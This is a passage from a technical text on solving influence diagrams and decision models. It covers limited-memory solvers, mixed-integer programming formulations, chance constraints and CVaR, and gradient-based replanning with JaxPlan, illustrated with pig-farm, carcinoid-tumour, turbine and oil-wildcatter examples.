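Limited memory keeps the tables smaller than perfect recall does, but the solver may no longer be able to settle one decision at a time and may have to consider combinations of policies. Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy exceeds a given expected utility, even if the graph has no loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows), its treewidth is 2 and no variable has more than three values. Calculating the expected utility of a given strategy is easy for such a diagram, so the difficulty comes from the number of strategies.

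Approximation can be just as hard. Suppose a diagram has θ probabilities and utilities, and no utility is negative. If variables may have any number of values, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor ρ of the optimum for any ρ between 1 and 2^θ, even when the treewidth is small. But if the treewidth and the number of values per variable both have fixed limits, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any chosen factor of the optimum.

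### Keeping several partial strategies

Mauá and colleagues' method, multiple policy updating, finds the exact optimum. It removes variables one at a time, as in ordinary variable elimination, but keeps a set of tables, each for a different combination of policies. It discards a table if another is at least as good in every entry. It first shifts the utilities so that none is negative, which ensures that discarding tables this way doesn't lose the optimum.

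In the fire station example, the solver adds 1 to each of the four utilities: the outcome and the cost of each unit. This raises every strategy's total by 4. After the solver has removed the outcome and the first two units, three candidates remain:

| Units 1 and 2 | Value if unit 3 goes | Value if unit 3 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 4.5 | 1 |
| Only one goes | 2 | 2 |
| Both wait | 3 | 3 |

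The solver discards "only one goes" because it is worse than "both wait" in both columns, but it has to keep the other two. When it adds the utility for unit 3, which is 0 for going and 1 for waiting, sending all three units gives 4.5 and sending none gives 4. Subtracting the added 4 from 4.5 gives the true optimum of 0.5. A method that kept only one candidate could easily choose wrongly. If it assumed unit 3 was equally likely to go or wait, it would value "both wait" at 3 and "both go" at only 2.75, and would discard the candidate that leads to the optimum.

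If a decision depends on observations, the method first splits it into one decision for each possible set of observed values. The farmer's second decision becomes one decision after a positive test and another after a negative test. "Treat if negative" is then worth 406 for an ill pig and 833 for a healthy one, while "treat if positive" is worth 514 and 857. The solver can discard the first policy because it is worth less in both cases, whatever the probability that the pig is ill.

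Mauá and colleagues solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies, much faster than an earlier integer-programming method. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of decisions, because sometimes no table is worse than another in every entry, so none can be discarded. The method is worth trying before settling for a local optimum, but a modeller can't be sure in advance that it will finish in a reasonable time.

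### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is a standard way to calculate probabilities in a large network. Neighbouring groups of variables repeatedly exchange tables, called messages, until the messages stop changing. Liu and Ihler extended it to decisions by rewriting the search for a strategy as a search for a joint distribution τ over all the variables:

log MEU = max_τ { E_τ[log(u × ∏ P)] + H(τ) − Σ H_τ(D | information at D) }

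Here u is the total utility, which must be positive, and ∏ P is the product of the chance nodes' probability tables. H is entropy, a measure of randomness, and the last sum runs over the decisions. This problem has no inferior local optima under perfect recall, but subtracting the entropies can create them when memory is limited.

Liu and Ihler reduce the problem by multiplying the last sum by 1 − ε, where ε is a "temperature". When ε is 1, the sum disappears and the problem becomes ordinary probability calculation. As ε approaches 0, it becomes the original decision problem. In the algorithm, a group of variables that contains a decision calculates a policy from the messages it receives. It gives option d a probability proportional to

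b(d, information)^(1/ε)

where b combines the option's expected utility with the probability of the information. If two options score 3 and 2, the better one has probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. The solver can start warm and cool down gradually, so it doesn't commit to a choice too early.

Another version adjusts all the policies slightly at the same time. It multiplies each option's current probability by its expected utility and rescales the results. This can help decisions change together, but it doesn't solve the fire station problem when each unit starts with a 0.5 probability of going. A unit gains from going only if the others each go with probability above about 0.53, so all three probabilities fall.

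On a junction tree, once the messages have converged and the temperature is close to 0, no change to a single policy can improve the strategy, which is the same guarantee that single policy updating gives. If the tree also respects the time order of all the decisions, as it can with perfect recall, the strategy is globally optimal. Very large models may need a graph with loops instead of a tree, and then neither guarantee applies.

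In Liu and Ihler's experiments on random diagrams with 20 nodes, all their methods did better than single policy updating when they used a junction tree. Their methods also did better on diagrams with 200 to 300 nodes. In a third experiment, each of nine sensors in a network decided whether to send a signal to its neighbours. Single policy updating did worst again, but gradual cooling also did relatively poorly because it made the method insensitive to its starting point, so the method could not benefit from several random starts. The experiments support belief propagation for problems with many interacting decisions, but they compare it with single policy updating rather than with the exact optimum.

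### Infinite horizons

A model with an infinite horizon has infinitely many decisions, so the solver cannot update each one separately. Van Gerven and Díez instead look for a stationary policy, a single rule that applies at every step, with a separate rule for the first step if necessary. A stationary policy can be optimal in an infinite-horizon MDP, but it is usually only an approximation when the state is hidden and memory is limited.

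On the pig farm, where the horizon is short, using a stationary rule costs the farmer about 3 kroner compared with the best limited-memory strategy, which can use a different rule in each month. The best stationary rule is to treat whenever the test is positive, which is worth 761.5 kroner.

To evaluate a stationary policy, the solver adds up the discounted utility over a finite number of slices, κ. Van Gerven and Díez give the formula

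κ = log_γ( ε(1 − γ) / (2u_max) )

where γ is the discount factor and u_max is the largest utility possible in one slice. The symbol ε now stands for a tolerance, and stopping after κ slices causes an error of at most ε/2. For their model of carcinoid tumours, a guaranteed error of at most 0.01 would take 580 quarterly slices, or 145 years, far more than the 40 slices they used.

Stationary policies are also harder to improve. In a finite diagram, the solver can choose the best option for each row of a policy separately. If a decision has k options and depends on r variables with m values each, the solver evaluates k options for each of m^r rows, or k × m^r in total. Under a stationary policy, changing a row also changes future decisions, so the best choice for each row depends on the others. An exhaustive search would compare k^(m^r) complete policies.

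Single rule updating avoids this by changing one row at a time. It keeps a change if expected utility rises and stops when no single-row change raises it. Each round requires only about k × m^r evaluations, but the method is more likely than single policy updating to get stuck in a local optimum, because it cannot change two rows of the same policy together.

Van Gerven and Díez therefore use simulated annealing first. Their version makes a small random change to the strategy and always accepts it if it is better. If the change lowers the expected utility from eu to eu′, they accept it with probability

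e^((eu′ − eu) / T)

The temperature T starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 0.5% at each step until it reaches about 0.0012, after about 1,200 steps. The probability that the search accepts a loss of 0.01 falls from 0.98 at the start to about 0.0003 at the end. Single rule updating then makes any remaining small improvements.

### Treating carcinoid tumours

Van Gerven and Díez applied these methods to patients with aggressive carcinoid tumours. Every three months, the doctor chooses no chemotherapy, a reduced dose or a standard dose. The drug can shrink the tumour, but it can also cause severe bone-marrow depression, which may be fatal.

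The decision depends on the patient's general health and two memory variables. One records whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow depression. The other is a treatment counter from 0 to 3, which goes up by one after a quarter with chemotherapy and down by one after a quarter without it. The policy has 40 rows, one for each combination of five health levels, four counter values and two values for past bone-marrow depression. With three options for each row, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible policies.

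Twenty runs of simulated annealing from random starting points all found the same strategy, with an expected utility of 1.795, measured in quality-adjusted life years minus a small cost for the drug. Single rule updating then raised this to 1.798, so the strategy from the 20 runs was not even a local optimum. Finding the same strategy in every run therefore doesn't prove that it is the best. Single rule updating alone found the same final strategy, so annealing was unnecessary in this case.

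The final policy divides patients into three groups: those in intensive care, those in better health who have never had severe bone-marrow depression, and those in better health who have had it. The policy doesn't use the treatment counter, so the doctor can choose a dose without it, although the model still needs it to predict how treatment affects the patient. Van Gerven and Díez add that a different summary of past treatment might have been useful.

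The physicians who worked on the project confirmed that they already followed this policy. Their agreement suggests that the model has no gross error, since a wrong sign or a missing side effect could easily have produced strange advice. It is much weaker evidence that the policy is best for patients, because the model may simply reproduce its builders' beliefs. An expert physician had helped build it and chosen which variables the decision could depend on. These did not include age, sex or a blood marker for the tumour, so the solver could not have found a policy that used them. Van Gerven and Díez planned to examine the model's assumptions if it disagreed with the doctors, but errors shared by the doctors and the model would not cause a disagreement. Testing the policy would require data on how patients fare under different treatments.

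### Limited memory or beliefs

The carcinoid model has one decision per step, so a modeller could also solve it as a POMDP. The policy would then depend on a belief about the hidden variables, such as tumour mass, as well as on what the doctor observes. The belief includes everything relevant from the past, so the solver can discard earlier observations without loss, and the modeller doesn't have to guess which ones will matter later. Van Gerven and Díez warn that solving a POMDP as a LIMID without memory variables will generally give a much lower expected utility.

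Even with beliefs, a POMDP for these patients would still need either the two memory variables or hidden variables in their place.

The main practical advantage of limited memory is that the modeller can choose how complicated the policy may be. Having fewer arrows into a decision speeds up calculation and shortens the policy table, but usually lowers expected utility. A doctor can follow the three-group carcinoid policy from a card, whereas a policy based on beliefs requires a probability calculation at every visit. Van Gerven and Díez expect people to find limited-memory policies easier to understand, but did not test this.

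Researchers who work with beliefs make a similar case for their approach. *A POMDP approach to influence diagram evaluation* reports that this approach can produce a more compact optimal strategy, which may be easier to interpret. The finite-state controller connects the two approaches. It is a kind of strategy graph in which the current node acts as the memory, so the user doesn't have to calculate a belief.

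For the pig farm, limited memory is the sensible choice if keeping records costs more than about 1 krone per pig. The carcinoid study does not show whether limited memory is sensible for its patients, because van Gerven and Díez did not also solve their model as a POMDP and compare the expected utilities.

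## Compiling the diagram into a mixed-integer program

A modeller can write the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and give it to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. When the solver finishes, it has proved that its strategy is optimal, with or without perfect recall. Single policy updating can stop at a suboptimal strategy, and multiple policy updating may take too long to finish. The program can also include limits on risk and spending, which methods that optimize one decision at a time cannot handle.

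### Policies as 0/1 variables

Every row of a policy table gets one variable per option. On the pig farm, z(treat | positive) is 1 if the farmer treats after a positive test and 0 if he doesn't. He must choose exactly one option in each row:

z(treat | positive) + z(leave | positive) = 1

With limited memory, the farmer has two decisions with two rows each and two options per row, so the program has 8 policy variables. With perfect recall, the second decision has 8 rows, so the total rises to 20.

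Expected utility is difficult to encode because it multiplies policies together. For example, the farmer leaves the pig alone after two negative tests only if z(leave | negative) is 1 in both months. The product of two unknowns is not linear, so the program needs extra variables to replace these products. The three formulations below differ in which variables they add.

A solver first lets each policy variable take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This gives the linear relaxation, which is much easier to solve and whose value is an upper bound on the expected utility of any strategy. The solver then uses such bounds in a branch-and-bound search. It picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. If the user stops the search early, the gap between the expected utility of the best strategy found and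 the highest remaining bound is the most that any other strategy could add.

### One variable for every path

*Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) creates a variable for every path, where a path assigns one value to each chance and decision node. The pig diagram has seven such nodes with two values each, so it has 2⁷ = 128 paths.

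On one path, a healthy pig tests negative, gets no injection, falls ill, tests positive, gets an injection and recovers before the sale. The chance probabilities along this path multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0648, and the farmer earns 1000 − 100 = 900 kroner. Write p(s) for this product on path s, U(s) for the path's total utility and π(s) for its probability under the chosen strategy. The program maximizes Σ π(s)U(s) subject to

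0 ≤ π(s) ≤ p(s)

π(s) ≤ z(choice | information), for each decision on the path

π(s) ≥ p(s) + Σ z(choice | information) − number of decisions

If the strategy makes both choices on the path, the first and last constraints force π(s) to equal 0.0648. If it makes a different choice at either decision, the middle constraint forces π(s) to 0. The modeller can drop the last constraint if every utility is positive, because maximising expected utility then makes each π(s) as large as possible.

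Salo and colleagues used this program to solve the limited-memory pig farm for up to seven months.

| Months | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected utility | 764 | 727 | 703 | 686 | 674 |
| Solution time (seconds) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 19.5 | 617 |

The four-month result shows that no strategy is worth more than 727 kroner. Single policy updating also found a strategy worth that much, but the upper limit of 732 did not rule out a better one. Counting paths makes the solution time grow quickly. In the table, adding each of the last two months multiplied it by more than 30.

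To list the next-best strategies, the modeller adds a constraint that at least one policy row must differ from the strategies already found, then solves again. In the three-month farm example, the second-best strategy is the stationary rule from the previous section, which is to treat after any positive test.

Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023), in *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, improved the formulation and added a quick method for finding a good starting strategy. Their version replaces π(s) with a variable x(s) that is 1 if the strategy follows the path and 0 otherwise. It then needs only one constraint for each policy variable:

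Σ x(s) ≤ Γ × z(choice | information)

The sum covers all the paths that contain this choice and this information, and Γ is at least the number of these paths that a strategy can follow. For example, 32 paths contain a positive first test and an injection in month 1. A strategy can follow at most 16 of them, because it specifies only one choice in month 2 for each combination of chance events, so Γ is 16. The pig farm model now needs 12 constraints but still has 128 path variables.

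### One variable for every state of a cluster

The programs in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* use small overlapping clusters of variables instead of full paths. In a rooted junction tree, among the clusters that contain a given variable, the one nearest the root must also contain all of that variable's parents.

The compiler builds the tree from the last variable backwards. Health 3 goes into a cluster with its parents, Health 2 and Treat 2. The later of these two is Treat 2, so the compiler attaches the cluster to the one for Treat 2. That cluster must contain Treat 2, its parent Test 2, and Health 2, which the compiler carries over from the Health 3 cluster. Continuing to the start gives seven clusters, apart from small ones for the utility nodes:

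- {Health 1}
- {Health 1, Test 1}
- {Health 1, Test 1, Treat 1}
- {Health 1, Treat 1, Health 2}
- {Health 2, Test 2}
- {Health 2, Test 2, Treat 2}
- {Health 2, Treat 2, Health 3}

Every combination of values in a cluster gets a variable μ, which is the probability of that combination. The seven clusters need 2 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 42 of these variables. The probabilities in each cluster must add up to 1, and neighbouring clusters must agree on the variables they share. For a chance node, the program multiplies by the number in the probability table:

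μ(Health 1, Treat 1, Health 2) = μ(Health 1, Treat 1) × P(Health 2 | Health 1, Treat 1)

For a decision, it would have to multiply by an unknown policy variable. Since that variable is 0 or 1, three linear constraints have the same effect:

μ(Health 1, Test 1, Treat 1) ≤ μ(Health 1, Test 1)

μ(Health 1, Test 1, Treat 1) ≤ b × z(Treat 1 | Test 1)

μ(Health 1, Test 1, Treat 1) ≥ μ(Health 1, Test 1) − b × (1 − z(Treat 1 | Test 1))

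Here b is an upper limit on μ(Health 1, Test 1), and 1 is always a valid choice. The probability that the pig is ill and tests positive in month 1 is 0.08. If the farmer treats after a positive test, the first and third constraints set the probability of "ill, positive, treated" to 0.08, whether b is 1 or its tightest value, 0.08. If he doesn't, the second constraint sets it to 0.

With perfect recall, the cluster for Treat 2 would also have to contain Test 1 and Treat 1, giving it five variables, as in the strong junction tree. The solver could then find the best strategy without integer variables. The paper proves that every soluble diagram can be solved this way, as a linear program, if the modeller chooses a suitable tree and adds certain extra equations, although the program may be very large.

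### One variable for every observable history

Terho and colleagues' 2026 reformulation of the path formulation replaces each group of path variables that must be equal with a single observation variable y. On the pig farm, two paths with the same test results and treatments differ only in the pig's health, which the farmer never sees, so any strategy follows both paths or neither. Each group is defined by the values of Test 1, Treat 1, Test 2 and Treat 2, so 16 observation variables replace the 128 path variables.

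Before the solver starts, a program adds up probability times utility over all the paths in each group. The sum becomes the coefficient of that group's observation variable. The best limited-memory strategy follows four groups:

| Test 1 | Treat 1 | Test 2 | Treat 2 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Leave | Positive | Treat | 46.24 |
| Positive | Leave | Negative | Leave | 68.58 |
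| Negative | Leave | Positive | Treat | 133.15 |
| Negative | Leave | Negative | Leave | 516.42 |

The coefficients add up to the expected utility of 764.39. Treating the pigs in the second row would raise its coefficient to 69.66, but the limited-memory farmer would then have to treat them in the fourth row too, because both rows share the policy variable z(leave | negative) for month 2. With perfect recall, each row has its own policy variable and the solver reaches an expected utility of 765.47.

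The observation variables obey the same kind of constraint as the path variables in Hankimaa and colleagues' version. Terho and colleagues also require that, for each combination of observed results, at most one combination of decisions has y = 1. On the pig farm, this allows at most one pair of treatments for each pair of test results.

### Counting variables and comparing bounds

The formulations grow at very different rates when the farmer has limited memory. The cluster counts below leave out the utility nodes.

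| Treatment decisions | Path variables | Observation variables | Cluster variables | Policy variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 16 | 42 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 64 | 62 | 12 |
| 6 | 524,288 | 4,096 | 122 | 24 |
| 12 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 16,777,216 | 242 | 48 |

The observation variables are the most compact choice for two decisions, but there are fewer cluster variables with three or more. Each extra month adds 20 cluster variables and multiplies the number of observation variables by four.

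Solving time depends on the tightness of the linear relaxation as well as the number of variables, because a loose upper bound forces the solver to explore more branches. Without the constraint that Terho and colleagues added, the relaxation of the two-decision pig farm with observation variables and Γ = 16 gives an upper bound of 2,864 kroner, nearly three times the price of a healthy pig. The bound is this high because the solver can set every policy variable to one half and still count all 16 observable histories in full. Adding the constraint lowers it to 781 kroner.

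The basic relaxation of the rooted junction tree gives an upper bound of 779 kroner. This equals the value of a diagram in which the farmer can see the pig's present health, because the relaxed policy may depend on everything in the decision's cluster. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* tightens the bound with larger clusters and extra equations, called valid cuts, that hold for every real strategy. On the pig farm, these changes lower the bound to 767.4 kroner, 3 kroner above the optimum.

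The paper tested the cuts on random limited-memory POMDPs with 20 decisions. With four observations and four actions at each step, there were about 10⁴⁸ strategies. The solver found the best strategy and proved it was optimal in all ten instances, taking about 71 seconds on average with the cuts and better values of b. These strategies were on average about 4% better than the starting strategies, which came from single policy updating. With ten observations and ten actions, there were 10²⁰⁰ strategies and no instance finished within an hour. The average remaining gap was about 4% with cuts and 10% without, so the method can be useful even when it cannot prove that a strategy is the best.

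### The turbine experiment

Terho and colleagues compared the three formulations on problems with less regular structures than the pig farm problem. In one, an operator looks after a turbine and the sensor that monitors it. The operator knows how many hours the turbine has run and has rough estimates of the condition of both parts. The operator first decides whether to inspect the sensor, the turbine or neither, then chooses one of two levels of maintenance or none. All nine chance variables are continuous, so the researchers divided each into two to six states.

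They generated 50 random instances of each size and allowed each instance one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. They ran Gurobi first with its default settings, then with restricted settings that used one processor thread, switched off preliminary simplification and quick searches for good solutions, and prioritized proving optimality. The table gives the average number of seconds to build and solve each model. Where the solver did not finish all 50 instances, the number it finished is in brackets and the average covers only those.

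| States | Observation, default | Junction tree, default | Path, default | Observation, restricted | Junction tree, restricted | Path, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 6.1 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 1,526 (37) |
| 3 | 2.6 | 42 | Out of memory | 0.84 | 1,104 (8) | Out of time |
| 4 | 49 | 758 (10) | Out of memory | 11 | Out of memory | Out of time |
| 5 | 303 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 62 | Out of memory | Out of time |
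| 6 | 1,111 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 322 | Out of memory | Out of time |

Only the formulation with observation variables could solve problems with five or six states, mainly because its model is smaller. Five of the nine chance variables inform a decision, so with six states there are 3 × 3 × 6⁵ = 69,984 observation variables, compared with 3 × 3 × 6⁹, or about 91 million, path variables. The junction-tree model has about a million variables and a million constraints.

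The experiment makes the turbine problem somewhat harder than necessary. Terho and colleagues adapted it from Mancuso and colleagues, who fixed the running hours and solved a separate diagram for each value. In the new version, the operator knows the hours at both decisions, so a modeller could still split the problem this way. Each diagram would be smaller under all three formulations, and the junction tree might then handle more states.

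### The oil-wildcatter experiment

In the second problem, a wildcatter orders all the geological tests they want at the start, sees the results and then decides whether to drill. The number of states stays fixed while the number of available tests rises from one to eight.

| Tests | Observation, default | Junction tree, default | Path, default | Observation, restricted | Junction tree, restricted | Path, restricted |
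|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 5.8 | 15 | 0.55 | 8.8 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 48 | 272 | 2.2 | 65 | 157 |
| 6 | 10 | 804 | 1,878 | 12 | 954 (49) | 2,332 (49) |
| 7 | 107 | Out of time | Out of time | Out of memory | Out of time | Out of time |
| 8 | Out of memory | Out of time | Out of time | Out of memory | Out of time | Out of time |

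The observation variables did best again, but they allowed only one more test than the other formulations, and only under the default settings. Just two variables, the oil and the geology of the site, are hidden from the wildcatter, and each has three states, so grouping the paths reduces their number only by a factor of nine. With eight tests, more than 33 million observation variables remain.

Building the model took much of the junction tree's time. With six tests and the default settings, the total was 804 seconds, of which Gurobi needed 8 to solve the model. It solved the model with observation variables in less than a second. Better software for building the junction-tree model could close much of the gap in total time.

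### Periodic and irregular problems

Junction trees suit periodic problems because each time step affects the next through only a few variables. On the pig farm, a month's health and treatment are enough to predict the next month's health. A longer horizon therefore adds more clusters without making any of them larger. The observation variables have to distinguish every sequence of tests and treatments, even if most of the sequence no longer matters.

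An irregular diagram may not have such narrow links. If many variables with many states affect one another, the tree needs large clusters and therefore very large tables. The number of observation variables doesn't depend on how many hidden variables there are or on the arrows between them, so the reformulation works best when there are few decisions, few observations and many hidden variables. A program still has to add up all the paths to calculate the coefficients, including the 91 million in the largest turbine problem, but it can divide this work among several processors.

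A small change to a problem can reverse the ranking. If the wildcatter can see each result before choosing the next test, the number of policy variables grows exponentially. Terho and colleagues found that the junction tree was more efficient in this case because its linear relaxation was tighter. They conclude that no formulation is best for every problem and that modellers need better guidance on which to choose. For now, a modeller can first count the variables in each formulation and, if the counts are close, try both on a small version of the problem.

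### Limits on bad outcomes and spending

The probability of any event is a sum of path probabilities, so a limit on it, called a chance constraint, is one more linear constraint. Herrala, Terho and Oliveira (2024), in *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees*, require the probability that a pig is ever ill to be below 40%.

On the two-decision farm, this limit rules out the best limited-memory strategy. Under that strategy, a pig stays healthy throughout with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.583, so it is ill at some point with probability 0.417. The best strategy that meets the limit treats no pigs in month 1 and every pig in month 2. This lowers the probability of illness to 0.352 and the expected utility from 764.4 to 754.4.

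The farmer could do better by choosing at random. If he treated just over a quarter of the pigs that test negative in month 2, along with all those that test positive, he would meet the limit and expect about 761.8 kroner. The program cannot find this strategy because its policy variables must be 0 or 1. Without such limits, some deterministic strategy is always optimal, so this restriction does not lower the best expected value.

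A budget constraint works the same way, with the probability limit set to zero. To spend no more than 200 kroner on injections per pig, the farmer requires every history with three injections to have probability 0. Logical rules, such as using equipment only after buying it, also take this form.

A constraint may require larger clusters in a junction tree. The probability that a pig is ever ill depends on its health in every month, but the ordinary tree has no cluster that contains all the health variables. Herrala and colleagues give an algorithm that adds the missing variables to the clusters between them. On 50 random pig farms of each size, from two to five breeding periods, they found this tree about ten times as fast as the path formulation.

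### Conditional value-at-risk

Instead of limiting a particular event, the decision maker may want to maximize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst share α of cases. Under the best limited-memory strategy, the farmer earns 200 kroner with probability 0.115, 300 with probability 0.180, and at least 900 otherwise. The worst 20% of cases consist of all the 200s and enough of the 300s to make up the remaining 0.085:

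CVaR = (0.115 × 200 + 0.085 × 300) / 0.2 = 242

Never treating raises this to 300, because the worst outcome is a pig that is still ill after a costly injection. A farmer who cares only about the worst 20% should therefore never treat, although this lowers his average earnings by 37 kroner. Three of the 16 strategies are not beaten on both measures at once:

| Strategy | Expected utility | Average of the worst 20% |
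|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 727.7 | 300 |
| Treat only in month 1, if the test is positive | 730.8 | 266 |
| Treat only in month 2, if the test is positive | 764.4 | 242 |

Maximizing a weighted average of the two measures may miss some reasonable compromises. For example, no choice of weights selects the middle strategy in the table. To find such strategies, Salo and colleagues add constraints that exclude the strategies already found and any that those strategies beat. In the four-month problem, four of the 64 strategies are not beaten on both measures by any other strategy.

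To calculate CVaR inside the program, the solver needs the probability of every possible total. It uses extra 0/1 variables to mark which totals lie below a cut-off. All the probability below the cut-off counts towards the worst share, along with just enough of the probability at the cut-off to reach α. The program then maximizes

(1/α) × Σ ρ(u) × u

where ρ(u) is the part of total u's probability that falls in the worst share.

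Maximizing CVaR requires a change to the observation variables. When the solver maximizes expected utility, setting the variable for a history that the strategy follows to 0 would lower the objective, because every utility is positive. When it maximizes CVaR, setting the variables for bad histories to 0 could improve the result. Terho and colleagues prevent this by requiring exactly one combination of decisions for each combination of observed results, instead of at most one.

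Junction trees lose some of their advantage with CVaR. They normally compute the expected value of each utility node separately and add the results, but CVaR depends on the total utility in each case. Herrala and colleagues therefore combine all the utility nodes into one, so every cluster after a treatment must include that treatment. With n treatments, the largest cluster has n + 2 variables instead of three. Even so, on the larger random pig farm problems, the junction tree was about a thousand times as fast as the path formulation.

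The observation variables did much better on an irregular problem. Terho and colleagues adapted a model of a Finnish lake, Tuusulanjärvi, in which a manager decides how closely to monitor the water and how much clean water to add. They maximized the average of the worst 20% of outcomes on 50 random instances of each size. With ten states per variable and Gurobi's default settings, solving with the observation variables took 1.7 seconds on average. The junction tree formulation solved none of these instances within an hour and only 37 of the 50 with nine states. The path formulation solved only one instance with five states.

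### When an irrelevant observation matters

Solvers that work backwards choose the best option in each situation separately. This is valid for expected utility, but not for CVaR or a chance constraint, because both depend on the whole distribution of outcomes. A risky choice after one test result may be acceptable only if the choices after the other results are safe.

For the same reason, an information arc that is irrelevant to expected utility can affect the best strategy. Suppose the farmer can see the pig's health, treats it in month 1 only if it is ill, and finds it healthy in month 2. He then maximizes expected utility by leaving it alone, whether or not he has already paid for an injection. D-separation would therefore let the solver delete the arc from Treat 1 to Treat 2.

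Now suppose he has a debt to pay and wants to end with at least 850 kroner.

| Injection in month 1 | Chance of at least 850 if left | Chance of at least 850 if treated |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Yes | 0.8 | 0 |

If he has not paid for an injection, he should treat the pig now, since a healthy pig will still bring him 900 kroner. If he has already paid for one, he should not treat the pig again, since another injection would leave him with at most 800. Without the arc from Treat 1, he would have to make the same choice in both cases.

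Keeping such arcs makes the program larger, and if the decision maker has limited memory, the diagram may also need a memory variable for the money already spent.

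## Compiling for gradient search and replanning

A 10 × 10 wildfire map has about 10⁶⁰ states, so no solver can list an action for each one. A replanning program instead plans only from the current state. It chooses a sequence of actions for the next few steps, takes the first one, observes what happens and then chooses a new sequence.

*JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024) describes two programs that compile RDDL models. JaxPlan turns the model into a simulator and uses derivatives to improve the actions, while GurobiPlan turns it into a mixed-integer program.

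### A short plan, revised at every step

From the present state s₁, the program solves

max over a₁, …, a_T′ of E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T′, a_T′) ]

where r is the reward and the window T′ is usually much shorter than the full horizon. The answer is one action per step instead of a table. When three pigs share one vet, the policy for month 2 has 256 rows, but a plan for both months is only six yes-or-no choices.

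The best fixed plan for a single pig is worth 754.4 kroner. It leaves the pig untreated in month 1 and treats it in month 2 regardless of the test results. If the farmer instead updates his belief after each test and plans again, he treats in month 2 only if one of the tests was positive. Replanning therefore achieves the optimal strategy, which is worth 765.47 kroner.

The window has to include the reward. If it stops before the sale, the farmer never treats, just as when the horizon is too short. A two-month window is enough here because early treatment is not worthwhile.

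### Turning a template into a simulator

JaxPlan compiles the template without grounding it, using JAX, a Python library that calculates the derivatives of a program automatically. Each parameterised variable becomes an array with one dimension per parameter, so a single array operation updates every pig at once. On a three-pig farm, `ill(pig)` is a list of three numbers, and a sum over pigs adds up the list.

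A derivative is useful only if a small change in an action causes a small change in the total reward. True-or-false values jump instead, so JaxPlan lets them lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and replaces each operation with a smooth one:

| RDDL | Soft version |
|---|---|
| a and b | a × b |
| not a | 1 − a |
| a or b | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| if c then a else b | ca + (1 − c)b |
| a > b | σ(w(a − b)) |
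| a == b | sech²(w(a − b)) |

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and sech²(x) is a bump that peaks at 1 when x = 0. The sharpness w controls how closely the comparisons match the exact ones. Gimelfarb and colleagues multiply by this parameter in some formulas and divide by it in others. The formulas here always multiply by w, so a larger w gives a closer match to the original model.

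The pig template pays the sale price when `month == SALE-MONTH`. With w = 1, the soft comparison is 0.42 one month before the sale, so the simulator pays 42% of the price early. With w = 10, it pays almost nothing early.

Random draws need a different trick. To draw a Bernoulli variable exactly, a program can take two random numbers g₁ and g₂ from a standard Gumbel distribution and return "true" if log p + g₁ is larger than log(1 − p) + g₂, which happens with probability p. JaxPlan softens this comparison too:

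z = σ( w[ log p + g₁ − log(1 − p) − g₂ ] )

For an ill pig that receives treatment, p = 0.5. If g₁ − g₂ is 1, z is 0.73 when w = 1 and 0.99995 when w = 10. The random numbers do not depend on the treatment, so the program can calculate how z would change if the treatment changed p.

### One pig rule in soft form

Let h be the pig's health this month (1 for ill, 0 for healthy) and t the treatment (1 for treat, 0 for leave). From month 1 onwards, the template's rule for illness becomes

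p = 0.5ht + (1 − ht)[ 0.9h + (1 − h)(0.1t + 0.2(1 − t)) ]

If h and t are both 0 or 1, this gives the four original probabilities. It simplifies to 0.9 − 0.4t for an ill pig and 0.2 − 0.1t for a healthy one. In month 2, raising t therefore increases the expected profit at a rate of 700 × 0.4 − 100 = 180 kroner for an ill pig and reduces it at a rate of 30 kroner for a healthy one. The gradient thus correctly favours treating an ill pig and leaving a healthy one untreated.

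The soft rule can give the wrong risk when h is a fraction, as it may be after a soft draw. With h = 0.5, it gives a risk of 0.55 without treatment and 0.5 with it, so an injection appears to save only 35 kroner. For a pig that is equally likely to be ill or healthy, the true risk with treatment is 0.3, and the injection saves 175 kroner. This happens because the template tests "ill and treated" and then "ill" again, and the soft rule multiplies the two conditions as if they were independent.

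The modeller can avoid this by asking first whether the pig is ill and then, in each case, whether it gets an injection:

p = h[0.5t + 0.9(1 − t)] + (1 − h)[0.1t + 0.2(1 − t)]

This version gives the correct value, 0.3. The two rules are equivalent in ordinary logic, so a modeller who tests the template only in an exact simulator would not notice the difference.

### Improving the actions and rounding them

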